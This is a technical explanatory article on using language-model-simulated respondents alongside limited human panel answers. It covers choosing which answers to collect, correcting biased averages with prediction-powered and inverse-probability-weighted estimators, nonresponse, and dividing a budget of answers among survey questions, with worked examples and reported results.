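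WAPA therefore partly measures how well strong models catch a weak one's mistakes. When Ding and colleagues filled in the unasked comparisons with the reference models' answers instead of the small model's, WAPA's lead over entropy fell from 3.6 points to 0.6, and its lead over reference disagreement fell from 3.0 to 0.4. A developer who already simulates her panel with the best models she can afford should expect leads closer to the smaller figures. She also has to pay to run the reference models, which processed about 510 million tokens for the Roleplay tests.

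The second test used survey answers from real people. The researchers took 3,130 Americans in four regions from the OpinionQA dataset, each with answers to the same 30 questions. WAPA again came first, by about 3.5 points on average utility, and in each region it beat random selection for the worst-predicted tenth by more than 3 points. Entropy did worse than random selection on average utility in three of the four regions, and reference disagreement did worse than random selection for the worst-predicted tenth in all four.

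Accuracy was poor, however. Before WAPA asked for any human answers, the simulator's utility was 42 to 44%, and after WAPA had used its 20% budget it was 58 to 60%. The questions had three to five options, and giving every option the same probability would score between 60 and 67% without any human answers. Qwen3-4B was so overconfident on these questions that a developer would have done better to discard its probabilities. The result shows that WAPA finds errors made by a bad simulator, but it is weaker evidence about how WAPA would perform with a good one.

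### Do better labels make a better model?

Ding and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on the Roleplay data, using real answers for the 20% of comparisons that each rule had chosen and the model's own predictions for the rest. They compared the results with a model trained only on predictions and one trained only on real answers. With extra weight on one group and ρ = −5, WAPA closed 75 to 86% of the gap between these benchmarks, compared with 50 to 59% for BAL-PM and 40 to 49% for entropy. The pattern held for new comparisons and for personas that were not in the training data.

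The distance between the two benchmarks was only 1.4 to 1.9 points of utility, so WAPA's lead over BAL-PM was 0.3 to 0.5 points for the average persona and 0.7 to 1.3 points for the worst-predicted tenth. Real answers mattered much more with Llama-3.1-8B, where the distance was over 6 points and WAPA closed only 28 to 33% of it. WAPA still led every other rule, but its average lead over entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 points. The finding that a fifth of the human answers gives four-fifths of the benefit therefore holds for one small model and did not extend to Llama-3.1-8B.

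The researchers also had people read what the trained models wrote. Thirteen raters, who did not know which model had written what, ranked four responses for each of 96 combinations of a persona and a prompt:

| Training data | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% real answers, chosen at random | 2.75 | 14.7% |
| 20% real answers, chosen by entropy | 2.65 | 20.1% |
| 20% real answers, chosen by WAPA | 2.30 | 27.3% |
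| All real answers | 2.31 | 37.9% |

This is encouraging but weak evidence. On the 20 combinations that several raters judged, two raters agreed on which of two responses was better 48% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers had picked the combinations partly for readability and, in some cases, because the responses differed. Language models judging the same responses ranked the four training sets in a different order, and one of them, DeepSeek, put the responses from random selection first. The raters were also judging whether a response suited someone else's written profile. The researchers did not ask the people whose preferences the models were supposed to serve, and in Roleplay no such people exist.

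WAPA has not yet run on a live panel, where some people ignore the question and answers arrive over days. This is the main limit on all its results. The personas always answer, never tire and never change their minds. A language model also generated their preferences, which may make them easier for other language models to predict. The OpinionQA respondents are real people, but they answered years before anyone chose which of their answers to reveal.

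### Choosing a question and its respondents together

WAPA assumes that the developer wants every person's verdict on every comparison. Often she would be content to ask a few well-chosen people and infer the other verdicts, which is the problem studied in research on *adaptive group elicitation*. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two lead authors, describes a system that works in rounds, choosing one question and a small set of people to answer it each time.

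The question comes first. The researchers trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on survey histories so that it predicts a person's next answer from the previous ones. For each candidate question, they simulate the answers and calculate how much more certain the model would become about a set of *target questions* that it will never get to ask. The *expected information gain* of question *x* is the sum, over all members of the group, of

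uncertainty about the target answers now − expected uncertainty after an answer to *x*.

This differs from routing by uncertainty because a very uncertain case can still rank low if the answer would not help predict judgments on other cases. In the running example, asking about the fraud-reporting case might also help predict the panel's views on other chatbots that act without permission, while asking about a chatbot's choice of emoji would help predict little else.

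The system then chooses whom to ask, using a second, much smaller model called a *graph neural network*. This model represents people, their characteristics and their answers as points in a network and learns which points belong together, so people with similar answers end up close to each other. If the developer can afford ten respondents, the system sorts everyone into ten clusters and asks the most central person in each. The model then predicts the other members' answers and adds them to the record as if they were real, and the next round begins.

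The researchers tested this on a US election survey (the CES), on OpinionQA, and on Twin-2K, a dataset on the personalities and economic preferences of 2,000 people. They trained the models on respondents from the South and tested them on respondents from the West. On the CES, with a tenth of the respondents answering in each round, predictions of the target answers were 17% more accurate than those of the best competing method after one round and 13% more accurate after four. These gains are relative, and accuracy remained modest. In one of the tests, accuracy after four rounds was 48.8% when a tenth of the people answered and only 50.7% when half of them did.

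Most of the improvement came from using the network to fill in missing answers. Having a language model fill them in separately for each person did not reliably beat leaving them blank. Choosing good questions gave a smaller but consistent improvement, as did asking a few real people each round instead of relying on the network alone. Planning several rounds ahead took far more computing and made almost no difference. This fits the theory that, if each extra answer is worth less than the one before, choosing the best question and then the best respondents in each round comes within a constant factor of the best possible plan.

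The method is attractive to a developer with a panel because one answer counts for many people, but that is also what makes it risky. The network's guesses enter the record alongside real answers and influence which question comes next, so an early mistake about a cluster can persist. Ding and colleagues tested the system only on surveys in which everyone's answers were already on file. A developer who wants the share of the panel giving a particular verdict, rather than each person's verdict, also can't simply average the collected answers, because the rule chose who gave them.

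### Whom the rules leave out

A rule that maximizes the average can neglect people in two ways. It can leave out people whom the simulator predicts badly, like the ten newcomers, because each answer from them removes less error than an answer from somebody else. It can also ignore that some people need higher utility than others, which is harder to notice. Suppose there is one question left and two candidates, one with a utility of 0.6 and the other with 0.3. Asking the second person raises the average more. But if the chatbot is a tutoring assistant and only the first person is a pupil, the developer may need the pupil's utility to be close to 1. Ding and colleagues use a similar two-person case to prove that the rule with the best average can miss a requirement that the budget could easily have met.

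They also prove that some set of weights will always meet such requirements, provided the budget allows it. However, the developer can't work out those weights from her data, because they depend on the simulator's real errors. Doubling the weight of one group, the simple method used in the experiments, has no such guarantee.

In the experiments, giving some personas more weight when choosing questions worked as intended. The researchers doubled the weight of a priority group, a random 10% of personas. At ρ = 1, that group received more than a third of all questions and its utility rose by 9 to 10 points, but average utility and the utility of the worst-predicted tenth both fell. Also lowering ρ to −5 left the group with a gain of about 4 points and reduced the average by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Lowering ρ without the extra weight raised the utility of the worst-predicted tenth by less than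 0.3 points. In these data, choosing a better score helped badly predicted people much more than choosing a fairer objective.

When Ding and colleagues gave priority to the people who started out worst predicted, those people gained 3.3 to 3.8 points. But others took their place at the bottom, and the worst-predicted tenth at the end was 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than without the priority. Even the direct effect faded after training. Doubling a group's weight changed the trained model's utility for that group by between −0.10 and +0.05 points. A developer who promises a community more influence over a chatbot therefore has to check the finished model as well as the number of questions the community was asked.

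Each of these rules also depends on estimates of who is badly served. If the simulator and the references are wrong about a group in the same way, for example because they all learned the same stereotype, the group's estimated utility is high, and a lower ρ directs questions away from it. Clustering can fail small minorities, because the most central person in a cluster is its most typical member, and a minority too small to form its own cluster will have its answers inferred from people unlike it. Seeking out dissenters instead can overstate how divided people are, as van der Meer and colleagues found.

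Representing a group better also means more work for its members. In the running example, WAPA would assign about 120 cases to each newcomer, but a panelist can answer at most 50. The optimality proof still holds with such a limit, since the developer can remove people from the list when they reach it. But her budget of 5,000 answers requires all 100 members to give 50 each, so WAPA would only determine which cases each member sees. The newcomers would rise from 0.75 to about 0.76 and remain the worst predicted. To do more for them, the developer would have to recruit more panelists like them, or pay them to answer more often and accept that frequent surveys may make them less typical of the people they represent.

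## Correcting for the fact that only some cases were asked

An acquisition rule gives the developer human answers only to the questions it selects. That is enough if she only wants better labels for those questions. But she may also want a single figure, such as the chatbot's average approval across all 1,000 cases, to publish or to compare two versions of the chatbot. Adding human answers for only the selected questions can make that figure less accurate, even if the answers themselves are accurate.

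### How correct answers can spoil an average

Suppose the simulator is confident about 800 of the cases and unsure about 200:

| Cases | Predicted approval | Panel's real approval | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 confident | 90% | 80% | 10 points too high |
| 200 unsure | 50% | 60% | 10 points too low |
| All 1,000 | 82% | 76% | 6 points too high |

The developer asks the panel about the 200 unsure cases and keeps the simulated answers for the rest. The panel's 60% replaces the simulator's 50%, so the overall average becomes 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%, which is 8 points too high. The original estimate was only 6 points too high, because the confident cases pushed the average up by 8 points and the unsure cases pulled it down by 2. Fixing only the unsure cases removed the error that partly cancelled the larger one.

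Other ways of using the same answers do even worse. The human answers alone average 60%. The simple adjustment in step 4 of the loop gives 92%, because the simulator was 10 points too low on the cases people checked and the adjustment adds 10 points everywhere. That works only when the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones. Even if all 100 panelists judged all 200 unsure cases, the estimate would still be 84%, because nobody would have judged the other 800.

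### Giving every case a chance

The remedy is *rectification*, which means using a sample of human answers to estimate the simulator's average error and then removing it. Its simplest form is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The developer draws *n* of her *N* cases at random and has people judge them. Write fⱼ for the simulator's prediction in case *j* and yⱼ for the human answer. Then

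estimate = average of fⱼ over all N cases + average of (yⱼ − fⱼ) over the n sampled cases.

A random sample contains confident and unsure cases in roughly the same proportions as the full set, so its average error is about −6 points. Adding that to 82% gives about 76%.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extend the idea so that the developer can still favour the cases where she expects large errors. Each case gets its own chance πⱼ of going to the panel. Write ξⱼ = 1 if the case goes and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is

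(1/N) × sum over all cases of [fⱼ + (yⱼ − fⱼ) × ξⱼ / πⱼ].

Dividing each case's error by the chance that the human panel was asked about it is called *inverse probability weighting*. A case with a 5% chance of being asked represents 20 similar cases, so its error counts 20 times. If every case has the same chance, the formula reduces to prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the developer gives each confident case a 5% chance and each unsure case a 50% chance:

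1. On average, 40 of the 800 confident cases and 100 of the 200 unsure cases go to the panel.
2. Each of the 40 confident cases has an error of −0.10, which counts 20 times. Together they contribute 40 × 20 × (−0.10) = −80.
3. Each of the 100 unsure cases has an error of +0.10, which counts twice. Together they contribute 100 × 2 × 0.10 = +20.
4. The total is −60. Divided by 1,000 cases, that is −6 points, and 82% − 6 = 76%.

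Without the weights, the 140 observed errors would average about +4 points, and the "corrected" estimate would be 86%.

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it equals the true value on average over many random draws. The average of ξⱼ/πⱼ is 1, so each term averages to fⱼ + (yⱼ − fⱼ) = yⱼ, however wrong fⱼ is. A bad simulator makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. However, the developer has to set each case's chance of being asked before she sees the answer, record it, and keep it above zero. A threshold rule fails the last condition because it gives every case a chance of either 0 or 1.

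### Which chances give the most precise estimate

Zrnic and Candès give the variance of the estimate as

(1/N) × [Var(y) + average of (yⱼ − fⱼ)² × (1/πⱼ − 1)].

The Var(y) term would remain even if people judged every case, because the formula treats the cases as a sample from a larger population. The other term comes from asking about only some of them. If people are asked about a case with probability π, and the typical size of its error is *e*, the case adds e²/π to the variance, so a small increase in π lowers the variance at a rate of e²/π². The developer gets the lowest variance from her budget when that rate is the same for every case, which happens when π is proportional to *e*.

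The right chance therefore depends on how large the simulator's error is likely to be. Uncertainty matters only as a clue to that. In the invented example the clue is worthless, because the simulator is 10 points off in both groups. Suppose that every case has exactly its group's error, and that 35 panelists judge each of about 140 cases, which uses 4,900 answers. All the designs below average 76%, but they differ in precision:

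| Chance for a confident case | Chance for an unsure case | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 14% | 0.9 points |
| 9.5% | 32% | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 50% | 1.4 points |
| 1% | 66% | 3.2 points |

Favouring the unsure cases makes the estimate less precise here, and equal chances do best.

Uncertainty can be a better guide with real data. Zrnic and Candès used a Pew survey, taken after the 2020 US election, that asked whether people approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's political messaging. There was only one question per candidate, so the choice was which people to ask. The researchers trained a statistical model on half of the respondents to predict approval from characteristics such as age, education and party. They treated the other half as people whose answers they could buy, and gave a higher chance of being asked to those whose predicted approval was close to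 50%.

They measured precision by the width of a 90% *confidence interval*, a range that should contain the true value in 90% of repeated trials. An interval's *coverage* is the percentage of trials in which it does contain the true value. All the methods they compared had adequate coverage. For the same width, uncertainty-based sampling needed about 25% fewer answers than random sampling with the same model. It needed over 85% fewer answers for Biden and over 70% fewer for Trump than a survey that used no model.

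These savings exclude the real answers used to train the model, which half of the respondents had given to the same question. A developer with new cases has no comparable answers. In a harder test, the researchers trained the starting model on only 10 respondents, and uncertainty-based sampling could then do worse than random sampling. Updating the model after every 100 new answers solved this problem and cut the number of answers by about 30 to 35% compared with random sampling and the fixed 10-person model.

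### Tiny chances and robust sampling

The worst failures come from cases that the simulator is sure about and gets wrong. In the companionship case (C), for example, the models predict 95% approval and the panel's real figure is 60%. If the developer gives this case a 1% chance of going to the panel and it is sent, its error of −35 points counts 100 times and lowers the estimate for all 1,000 cases by 3.5 points. If it isn't sent, the estimate isn't corrected for that error. The estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off.

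Zrnic and Candès recommend mixing the uncertainty-based chances with equal ones, by default half and half when no past data exist to tune the mixture. In the table above, a half-and-half mixture turns 5% and 50% into 9.5% and 32%. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, replace the fixed mixture with one that depends on how good the uncertainty scores turn out to be. Their procedure has four steps:

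1. Ask everyone in an initial batch, which counts towards the budget, and use the answers to estimate how large the errors are for different kinds of case.
2. Draw up a range of sampling plans that runs from purely uncertainty-based to purely random, all with the same expected number of answers.
3. For each plan, calculate the variance in the worst case, allowing for the error estimates to be wrong by up to a set amount.
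4. Pick the plan with the smallest worst-case variance.

If the initial batch is small and the error estimates are poor, the procedure moves towards random sampling. As the batch grows, it relies more on the scores. On the Pew data, plain uncertainty-based sampling did worse than random sampling when the researchers had little data to estimate the errors, while the robust version was no worse than either at any batch size.

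They also tested it on texts that GPT-4o had labelled with a stated confidence, estimating the share of right-leaning articles, the share of headlines with misinformation, and the link between hedging and politeness in online requests. They set each text's chance of going to people in proportion to 1 minus GPT-4o's confidence, so a text at 99% was one-fiftieth as likely to be sent as one at 50%. This often produced very wide intervals, because the model was overconfident. The robust version was essentially never worse than random or plain uncertainty-based sampling, and sometimes much better than both.

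The proof that the chosen plan is at least as good as either extreme applies to large samples and assumes accurate estimates of the errors. The result also depends on how much error the developer allows for in step 3. In the invented example, correct estimates would lead her to a plan very close to random sampling.

### Is choosing better than drawing at random?

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, question whether uncertainty scores help at all when the developer updates the model as answers arrive. They reran Zrnic and Candès's published code on the same Pew survey and changed only the weight on random sampling. Giving random sampling all the weight produced slightly narrower intervals than the default half-and-half mixture. They found a similar pattern on politeness scores, wine ratings and an invented dataset.

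They then designed a rule that sets the chance of asking humans about a case from past errors, without looking at the current case. In theory and in their tests, this chance soon became constant, which amounts to random sampling. The rule's intervals were about as narrow as the uncertainty-based mixture's, and marginally narrower on two of the four datasets. Both rules beat random sampling paired with a model that was never updated, which suggests that most of the benefit in this setting came from updating the model. The theory covers only rules that ignore the current case, so looking at it might still help.

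How much choosing whom to ask can save depends on how confident the model is about each person. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half the people a 90% chance of approving and the other half a 50% chance. The typical error in predicting one person's yes/no answer is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for the first half and 0.5 for the second, so the best plan asks the unsure half only 1.7 times as often. That plan needs about 6% fewer answers than random sampling. Asking the unsure half five times as often, in line with Zrnic and Candès's uncertainty score for yes/no questions, would need 24% more answers than random sampling. If the model instead gave the confident half a 99% chance and were still calibrated, the best plan would save about 31%.

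Using the simulator's uncertainty to choose which people or cases to ask about helps when the simulator is nearly certain about many of them and is usually right. Some survey questions are like this because party loyalty makes the answers predictable. New value-laden cases probably aren't, so a developer should start by giving every case a nearly equal chance of going to human panelists, and move away from that only if her own data show that the simulator is wrong more often when it is less confident.

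### Tests on language models' labels

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to texts labelled by a language model. In this version, called *confidence-driven inference*, GPT-4o labels each text and then outputs a probability that its label is correct. As human labels come in, a second model is trained to predict GPT-4o's error from that probability. Each remaining text then gets a chance of being sent for human labelling that is proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error.

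The estimate also includes a number λ between 0 and 1 that controls how much weight the model's labels get:

(1/N) × sum over all texts of [λfⱼ + (yⱼ − λfⱼ) × ξⱼ / πⱼ].

At λ = 0 the model's labels are ignored, and at λ = 1 they count in full. The researchers choose the λ that gives the smallest error, so for a given set of sampling probabilities, using the model's labels can't be worse than ignoring them. Poorly chosen probabilities can still make the estimate worse than one from a plain random sample.

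The tests used 5,480 online requests, 2,300 headlines about global warming and 2,000 news articles, all of which already had human labels. The table gives results for 500 human labels, averaged over 100 trials. A gain of 30% means that the 500 labels were worth as much as 650 labels without a model. Coverage should be about 90%.

| What they estimated | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, random sampling with λ = 1 | Coverage using only GPT-4o's labels |
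|---|---|---|---|
| Link between hedging and politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Link between "we" or "us" and politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words like "proven" and agreement that global warming is serious | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

Coverage for the confidence-driven method was between 91% and 97%. GPT-4o's labels alone gave mostly useless intervals. In the global-warming task they even pointed in the wrong direction, although GPT-4o agreed with people most on that task.

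The comparison with random sampling doesn't isolate the effect of choosing texts by confidence, because the confidence-driven method also tunes λ. Tuning λ alone would have raised the two negative gains to about zero or higher, even with random sampling. Random sampling did nearly as well as the confidence-driven method on the two tasks that estimate a share, which are the closest to what a developer wants from a panel.

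Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested corrections of this kind on a larger scale. By "hacking" they mean reaching a wrong scientific conclusion because of how a researcher set up the model, on purpose or by accident. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models, collected 13 million labels, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. About 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels with the best models, and half differed with small models.

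They then tried 21 ways of adding human labels, which varied both in how they chose texts for people and in how they corrected the result:

- A sample of just 100 human labels, with no model labels at all, kept false positives (effects that don't exist) to around 10%. Mixing human and model labels without a correction gave 30 to 40%.
- Corrections, including confidence-driven inference, brought false positives down to the intended level. But they raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.
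- With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was still about 20%.

Correction causes more real effects to be missed because the corrected estimate includes the uncertainty that comes from asking humans about only some cases. In the invented example, the simulator's figure for 1,000 cases looks exact, but when cases have a 5% or 50% chance of going to humans, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the developer measured two versions of her chatbot this way and approval was really 2 points higher for one, a standard test would detect the difference only about one time in six.

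Baumann and colleagues also show that, by picking among the tested models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. A developer who tries several simulators and reports the one she likes best has the same freedom. Random human checks limit that freedom only if she chooses the simulator, the prompt and the sampling probabilities before she looks at the results.

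### People who don't answer

We have assumed so far that everyone the developer asks answers. If some people decline, πⱼ is no longer the chance of getting an answer, and the weights are wrong.

Suppose she puts case C to all 100 panelists, of whom 60 approve and 40 disapprove. If 90% of the approvers respond but only 45% of the disapprovers do, she receives 54 approvals and 18 disapprovals, so approval looks like 75%. Disapprovers might skip the question because it upsets them. Weighting each answer by the chance that she *asked* changes nothing, because she asked everyone.

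The fix depends on why people are missing. If panelists under 30 respond less often than the others, whatever their opinion, the developer can give more weight to the answers of those who do respond, as Pew does. Statisticians call this *missing at random*: after accounting for what she knows about people, whether they respond doesn't depend on the answer they would have given. If it does depend on their opinion, she can't work out the right weights without the missing answers. She can be certain only that real approval lies between 54%, if all 28 missing panelists disapprove, and 82%, if they all approve.

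Tigre and Souto measured how badly a correction fails in that situation. Their estimator has the same form as Zrnic and Candès's, but it replaces the known chance πⱼ with an estimate of how likely each invited person was to respond. They treat the simulated answer as one more known fact about the person.

Researchers took two datasets with both real and simulated answers, one with 2,286 US voters and the other with 2,058 consumers, and hid some of the real answers. When the choice of which answers to hide depended only on recorded facts, the corrected estimates were almost exactly right, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95 to 97% of trials. When it depended on the answers themselves, estimates of how warmly voters felt towards each party, on a 0-to-100 scale, were off by 5.3 and 5.7 points. Across all outcomes in that condition, coverage fell to between 0 and 4%.

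Coverage falls sharply because the interval is narrow and centred on the wrong value. Collecting more answers would narrow it further, making the result look more certain without bringing it closer to the truth.

Tigre and Souto also ran simulations on invented data, where they knew the correct models. The estimates were nearly unbiased if either the model of who responds or the model of what people answer was right. But when only the model of the answers was right, the 95% intervals covered the truth in 88 to 94% of trials. When nonresponse depended on the missing answer, neither model helped.

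Neither dataset recorded who had declined to take part, so the researchers imposed the nonresponse themselves. The results show what the correction does under each kind of nonresponse, but not which kind a real panel has.

A standing panel has an advantage here because the developer knows all 100 members, whom she asked and who answered, and she has their past answers. If a panelist's earlier views on AI companionship predict both his opinion of case C and his willingness to answer, including those views in the model makes the missing-at-random assumption more plausible. She has no such record for people who refused to join the panel. That doesn't matter in the running example, where the target is the panel's verdict, but it does for anyone who wants to describe the public.

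### Trust, correct or walk away

Tigre and Souto turn these conditions into a decision with three possible outcomes. They first separate two reasons a simulated panel can be wrong. It may represent the wrong people, for example too many young city-dwellers, or it may give the wrong answers for the right people. Reweighting can fix the mix of people but not the wrong answers.

| Decision | What it requires |
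|---|---|
| Trust the simulated result | Real answers, kept out of the simulator's construction, that show its predictions track people in every group that matters, plus enough simulated people who resemble the target population |
| Correct it | All of the above, plus a list of everyone invited, who responded, and good reason to think that nonresponse doesn't depend on the missing answers |
| Walk away | Any serious failure, such as models that rank the groups differently, or a group in which the simulated answers move in the opposite direction from the real ones |

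When the records needed for a correction don't exist, Tigre and Souto have the researcher report that no correction is available instead of switching to a weaker method.

A decision to trust simulated panelists applies only to the kind of question, population, model version and prompt that were tested. In the consumer dataset, for example, simulated shoppers bought products 43.1% of the time and real ones 44.1%, and the predictions tracked real answers well in every age and income group, so the result passed the test. But the same data failed the test for a company that wanted to target only high earners.

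The cut-offs are rules of thumb. For instance, a group passes if the real answers rise by between 0.5 and 1.5 points for each point in the simulated ones, but the researchers say their simulations don't validate this range. They also withdraw one of their own corrections from before the revision. One of its terms cancelled out exactly, so the estimated error never affected the result. The correction had looked successful because the average of the real answers largely determined the estimate. A developer who tests a correction should therefore compare it with the plain average of her human answers to see whether the simulator contributes anything.

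### Good averages and good training labels

A method that gives an unbiased average can still give very poor labels for individual cases. In the invented example, a confident case has a 5% chance of going to the panel. If it goes, its corrected value is 90% + 20 × (80% − 90%) = −110%, and if it doesn't, its value stays at 90%. These values average out to the true 80% over many draws, but an approval rate of −110% can't be used to train a chatbot.

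Applying the average correction to every case doesn't work either. Taking 6 points off each prediction lowers predicted approval for the confident cases from 90% to 84%, closer to the panel's real 80%, but lowers it for the unsure cases from 50% to 44%, further from the panel's real 60%. An average correction can also make predictions worse for some groups of people. Tigre and Souto cite 2025 work in which correcting the average for the whole population cut the error for non-Hispanic white respondents by 44.7% and increased it for women by 58.5%. A developer who needs accurate figures for each group has to estimate each group's error separately, which takes a random sample from each.

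For training, replacing the unsure cases' labels is a reasonable choice even though it distorts the average. If the panel's answers were exact, replacing all 200 would reduce the average error per label from 10 points to 8. Sampling about 140 cases with chances of 5% and 50% would reduce it only to 8.6. Zrnic and Candès note that their sampling rules differ from those of active learning because their goal is an accurate estimate rather than a good predictor.

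The developer can use her 5,000 panel answers both to improve the labels and to correct the average. WAPA and similar rules always pick the highest-scoring questions, so the answers they collect can't support an unbiased average. But she can have 25 panelists judge each of 40 randomly chosen cases, as she would to train an error predictor. Those 1,000 answers also correct the average, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, and she can use the other 4,000 wherever they improve the labels most. For every case, she should record its chance of going to the panel, whom she asked and who answered, because she can't reliably reconstruct those facts later.

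## Dividing a fixed number of human answers among questions

The corrections described so far mostly help estimate a single figure, such as average approval over all 1,000 cases. A pollster usually wants a separate figure for each survey question, and she has to decide how many people will answer each one before collecting any answers. The default is to split the answers evenly, which wastes some of them if a few figures are much harder to estimate than the rest.

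### From Neyman's rule to rectification difficulty

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a sample among the parts of a population, such as regions. He found that the most precise sample need not have the same proportions as the population. If incomes vary widely in one region and little in another, an extra interview in the first region improves the estimate more. If the parts are the same size and every interview costs the same, the number of interviews in each part should be proportional to the standard deviation within it.

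The same reasoning applies to questions. If a share θ of people would say yes, one person's answer has a variance of θ(1 − θ), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so under Neyman's rule the 50% question gets five answers for every three that go to the 90% question.

A simulator changes the calculation because it can predict part of the variation between people. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, work with the prediction-powered estimator in its adjustable form, where λ is the weight on the simulated answers. Write *y* for a person's real answer and ŷ for the simulated answer of the same person. With *n* human answers and a practically unlimited supply of simulated ones, the variance of the question's estimate is A/n, where

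A = variance of (y − λŷ) across people, at the λ between 0 and 1 that makes it smallest.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan call A the question's *rectification difficulty*. It is the variance that each human answer still has to average out after the simulator has helped as much as it can. Unless the best λ hits one of its limits,

A = variance of y × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real answers across people. A correlation of 0.3 removes only 9% of the variance, 0.5 removes 25%, and 0.9 removes 81%.

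The best division of the budget gives question *q* a number of answers proportional to

√(w_q × A_q / c_q),

where w_q is the importance of the question and c_q is the cost of one answer to it. This is Neyman's rule with rectification difficulty in place of the human variance.

### Seven hundred answers for two questions

Suppose a pollster with a large panel can collect 700 answers for two equally important questions, with difficulties of 0.04 and 0.25, and an answer costs the same for both. The square roots of the difficulties are 0.2 and 0.5, so the rule assigns 200 answers to the first question and 500 to the second.

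| How she divides the answers | First question | Second question | Standard errors (points) | Sum of the variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 350 | 350 | 1.1 and 2.7 | 0.00083 |
| In proportion to difficulty | 97 | 603 | 2.0 and 2.0 | 0.00083 |
| In proportion to the square root of difficulty | 200 | 500 | 1.4 and 2.2 | 0.00070 |

The square-root rule makes the sum of the variances 15.5% lower than an even split does. An even split would need 829 answers to match it. Dividing answers in proportion to difficulty itself gives too many to the harder questions, and the sum is exactly the same as with an even split. This is true for any set of equally important questions with equal costs.

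The square root follows from the same argument as the best sampling chances. At the best division, one more answer to any question would lower the variance by the same amount, about A/n². With 350 answers to each question, one more answer to the hard question lowers the variance about six times as much as one more to the easy question. With 200 answers to the easy question and 500 to the hard one, the reductions are equal.

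The rule accounts for cost and importance in the same way. If the second question requires panelists to read a long chatbot conversation and each answer costs four times as much, the rule assigns it 250 answers for every 200 to the first question, instead of 500. The square root minimizes squared errors. A pollster who wants the smallest average absolute error should use cube roots, which give 246 answers to the first question and 454 to the second if answers to both questions cost the same.

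### Why accuracy and public division mislead

The questions on which the simulator is least accurate do not necessarily need the most human answers. If a simulator rates everything exactly one point too high for every person, its difficulty is zero, because a single human answer would reveal the error and correct the whole estimate. If a simulator instead gives every panelist the public's true average, its estimate is perfect, but its difficulty is the full variance of the human answers. The correction does not rely on the simulator's average, so it benefits only from predictions of how people differ from one another.

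In the running example, the developer's three models predict one approval rate per case, the same for every panelist. However accurate these rates are, they don't make her human answers more informative under this method. To benefit, she would have to simulate panelists individually, although asking a model for the whole distribution of answers tends to produce more accurate shares.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan found the same mismatch in their data. Among 14 groups of behavioural-economics questions, the simulator's accuracy was fourth highest on *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to sway people's estimates. But the simulator was almost no use for correction there, with an average best λ of 0.01. The group ranked tenth in difficulty, counting from the easiest.

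How much people disagree on a question should determine its share of the human answers only when there is no simulator. For example, a partisan question might split people 50/50, with a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real answers, while another splits them 80/20 and its simulated answers don't help predict individual responses. The human variances are 0.25 and 0.16, so Neyman's original rule gives the partisan question 56% of the answers. But the variances left after accounting for the simulated answers are about 0.05 and 0.16, so the partisan question should get only 35%.

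### Predicting difficulty before anyone answers

Difficulty depends on how real and simulated answers vary together, which nobody can observe for a question that no human has answered. Ye and Yoganarasimhan predict it from earlier surveys:

1. Take questions that people have already answered, simulate the same respondents' answers, and calculate each question's difficulty.
2. Convert the wording and answer options of each question into an embedding, and train a regression to predict the logarithm of the difficulty from it.
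3. Predict the difficulty of the new questions and divide the budget by the rule.
4. Once the answers arrive, work out λ again from the new data and correct the estimates.

Wrong predictions at step 3 give some questions too many human answers and others too few, but they don't bias the final estimates, because step 4 uses only new answers and new simulations. Multiplying every prediction by the same factor doesn't change the allocation. If every prediction is within a factor of two of the truth, the researchers' bound implies that the summed variance is at most 12.5% above the minimum. That worst-case increase is about as large as the gains they report, so the predictions need to be fairly accurate.

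Estimating each question's difficulty from a pilot study worked less well than predicting it from past surveys. With 2,000 answers for 68 questions, a pilot of ten answers per question made the error 4.6% larger than an even split did, because ten answers are too few to estimate difficulty well. A pilot of twenty per question reduced the error by 8.7%, compared with 11.4% for predictions from past surveys. When a panel answers the same questions repeatedly, the pollster can reuse the old difficulties, which correlated at 0.99 with the new ones in a later survey wave.

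### What the rule saved in two surveys

The first test used the Twin-2K data on behavioural economics, where GPT-4o had answered the questions in the role of each respondent. The second used the 2024 US election survey (the CES), where Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated answers from demographic profiles. In both, the researchers treated the full set of human answers as the truth, repeatedly drew small samples from it, and measured the squared error of the estimates. The baseline divided the human answers evenly among the questions and used no simulator. Each group of related questions was entirely in either the training data or the test data.

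| | Behavioural economics | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 68 | 133 |
| Error reduction, simulator with an even split | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Error reduction, simulator with predicted difficulties | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Error reduction, simulator with true difficulties (the oracle) | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| Share of the oracle's gain that the predictions achieved | 78.6% | 61.3% |
| Correlation between predicted and true difficulty rankings | 0.73 | 0.48 |
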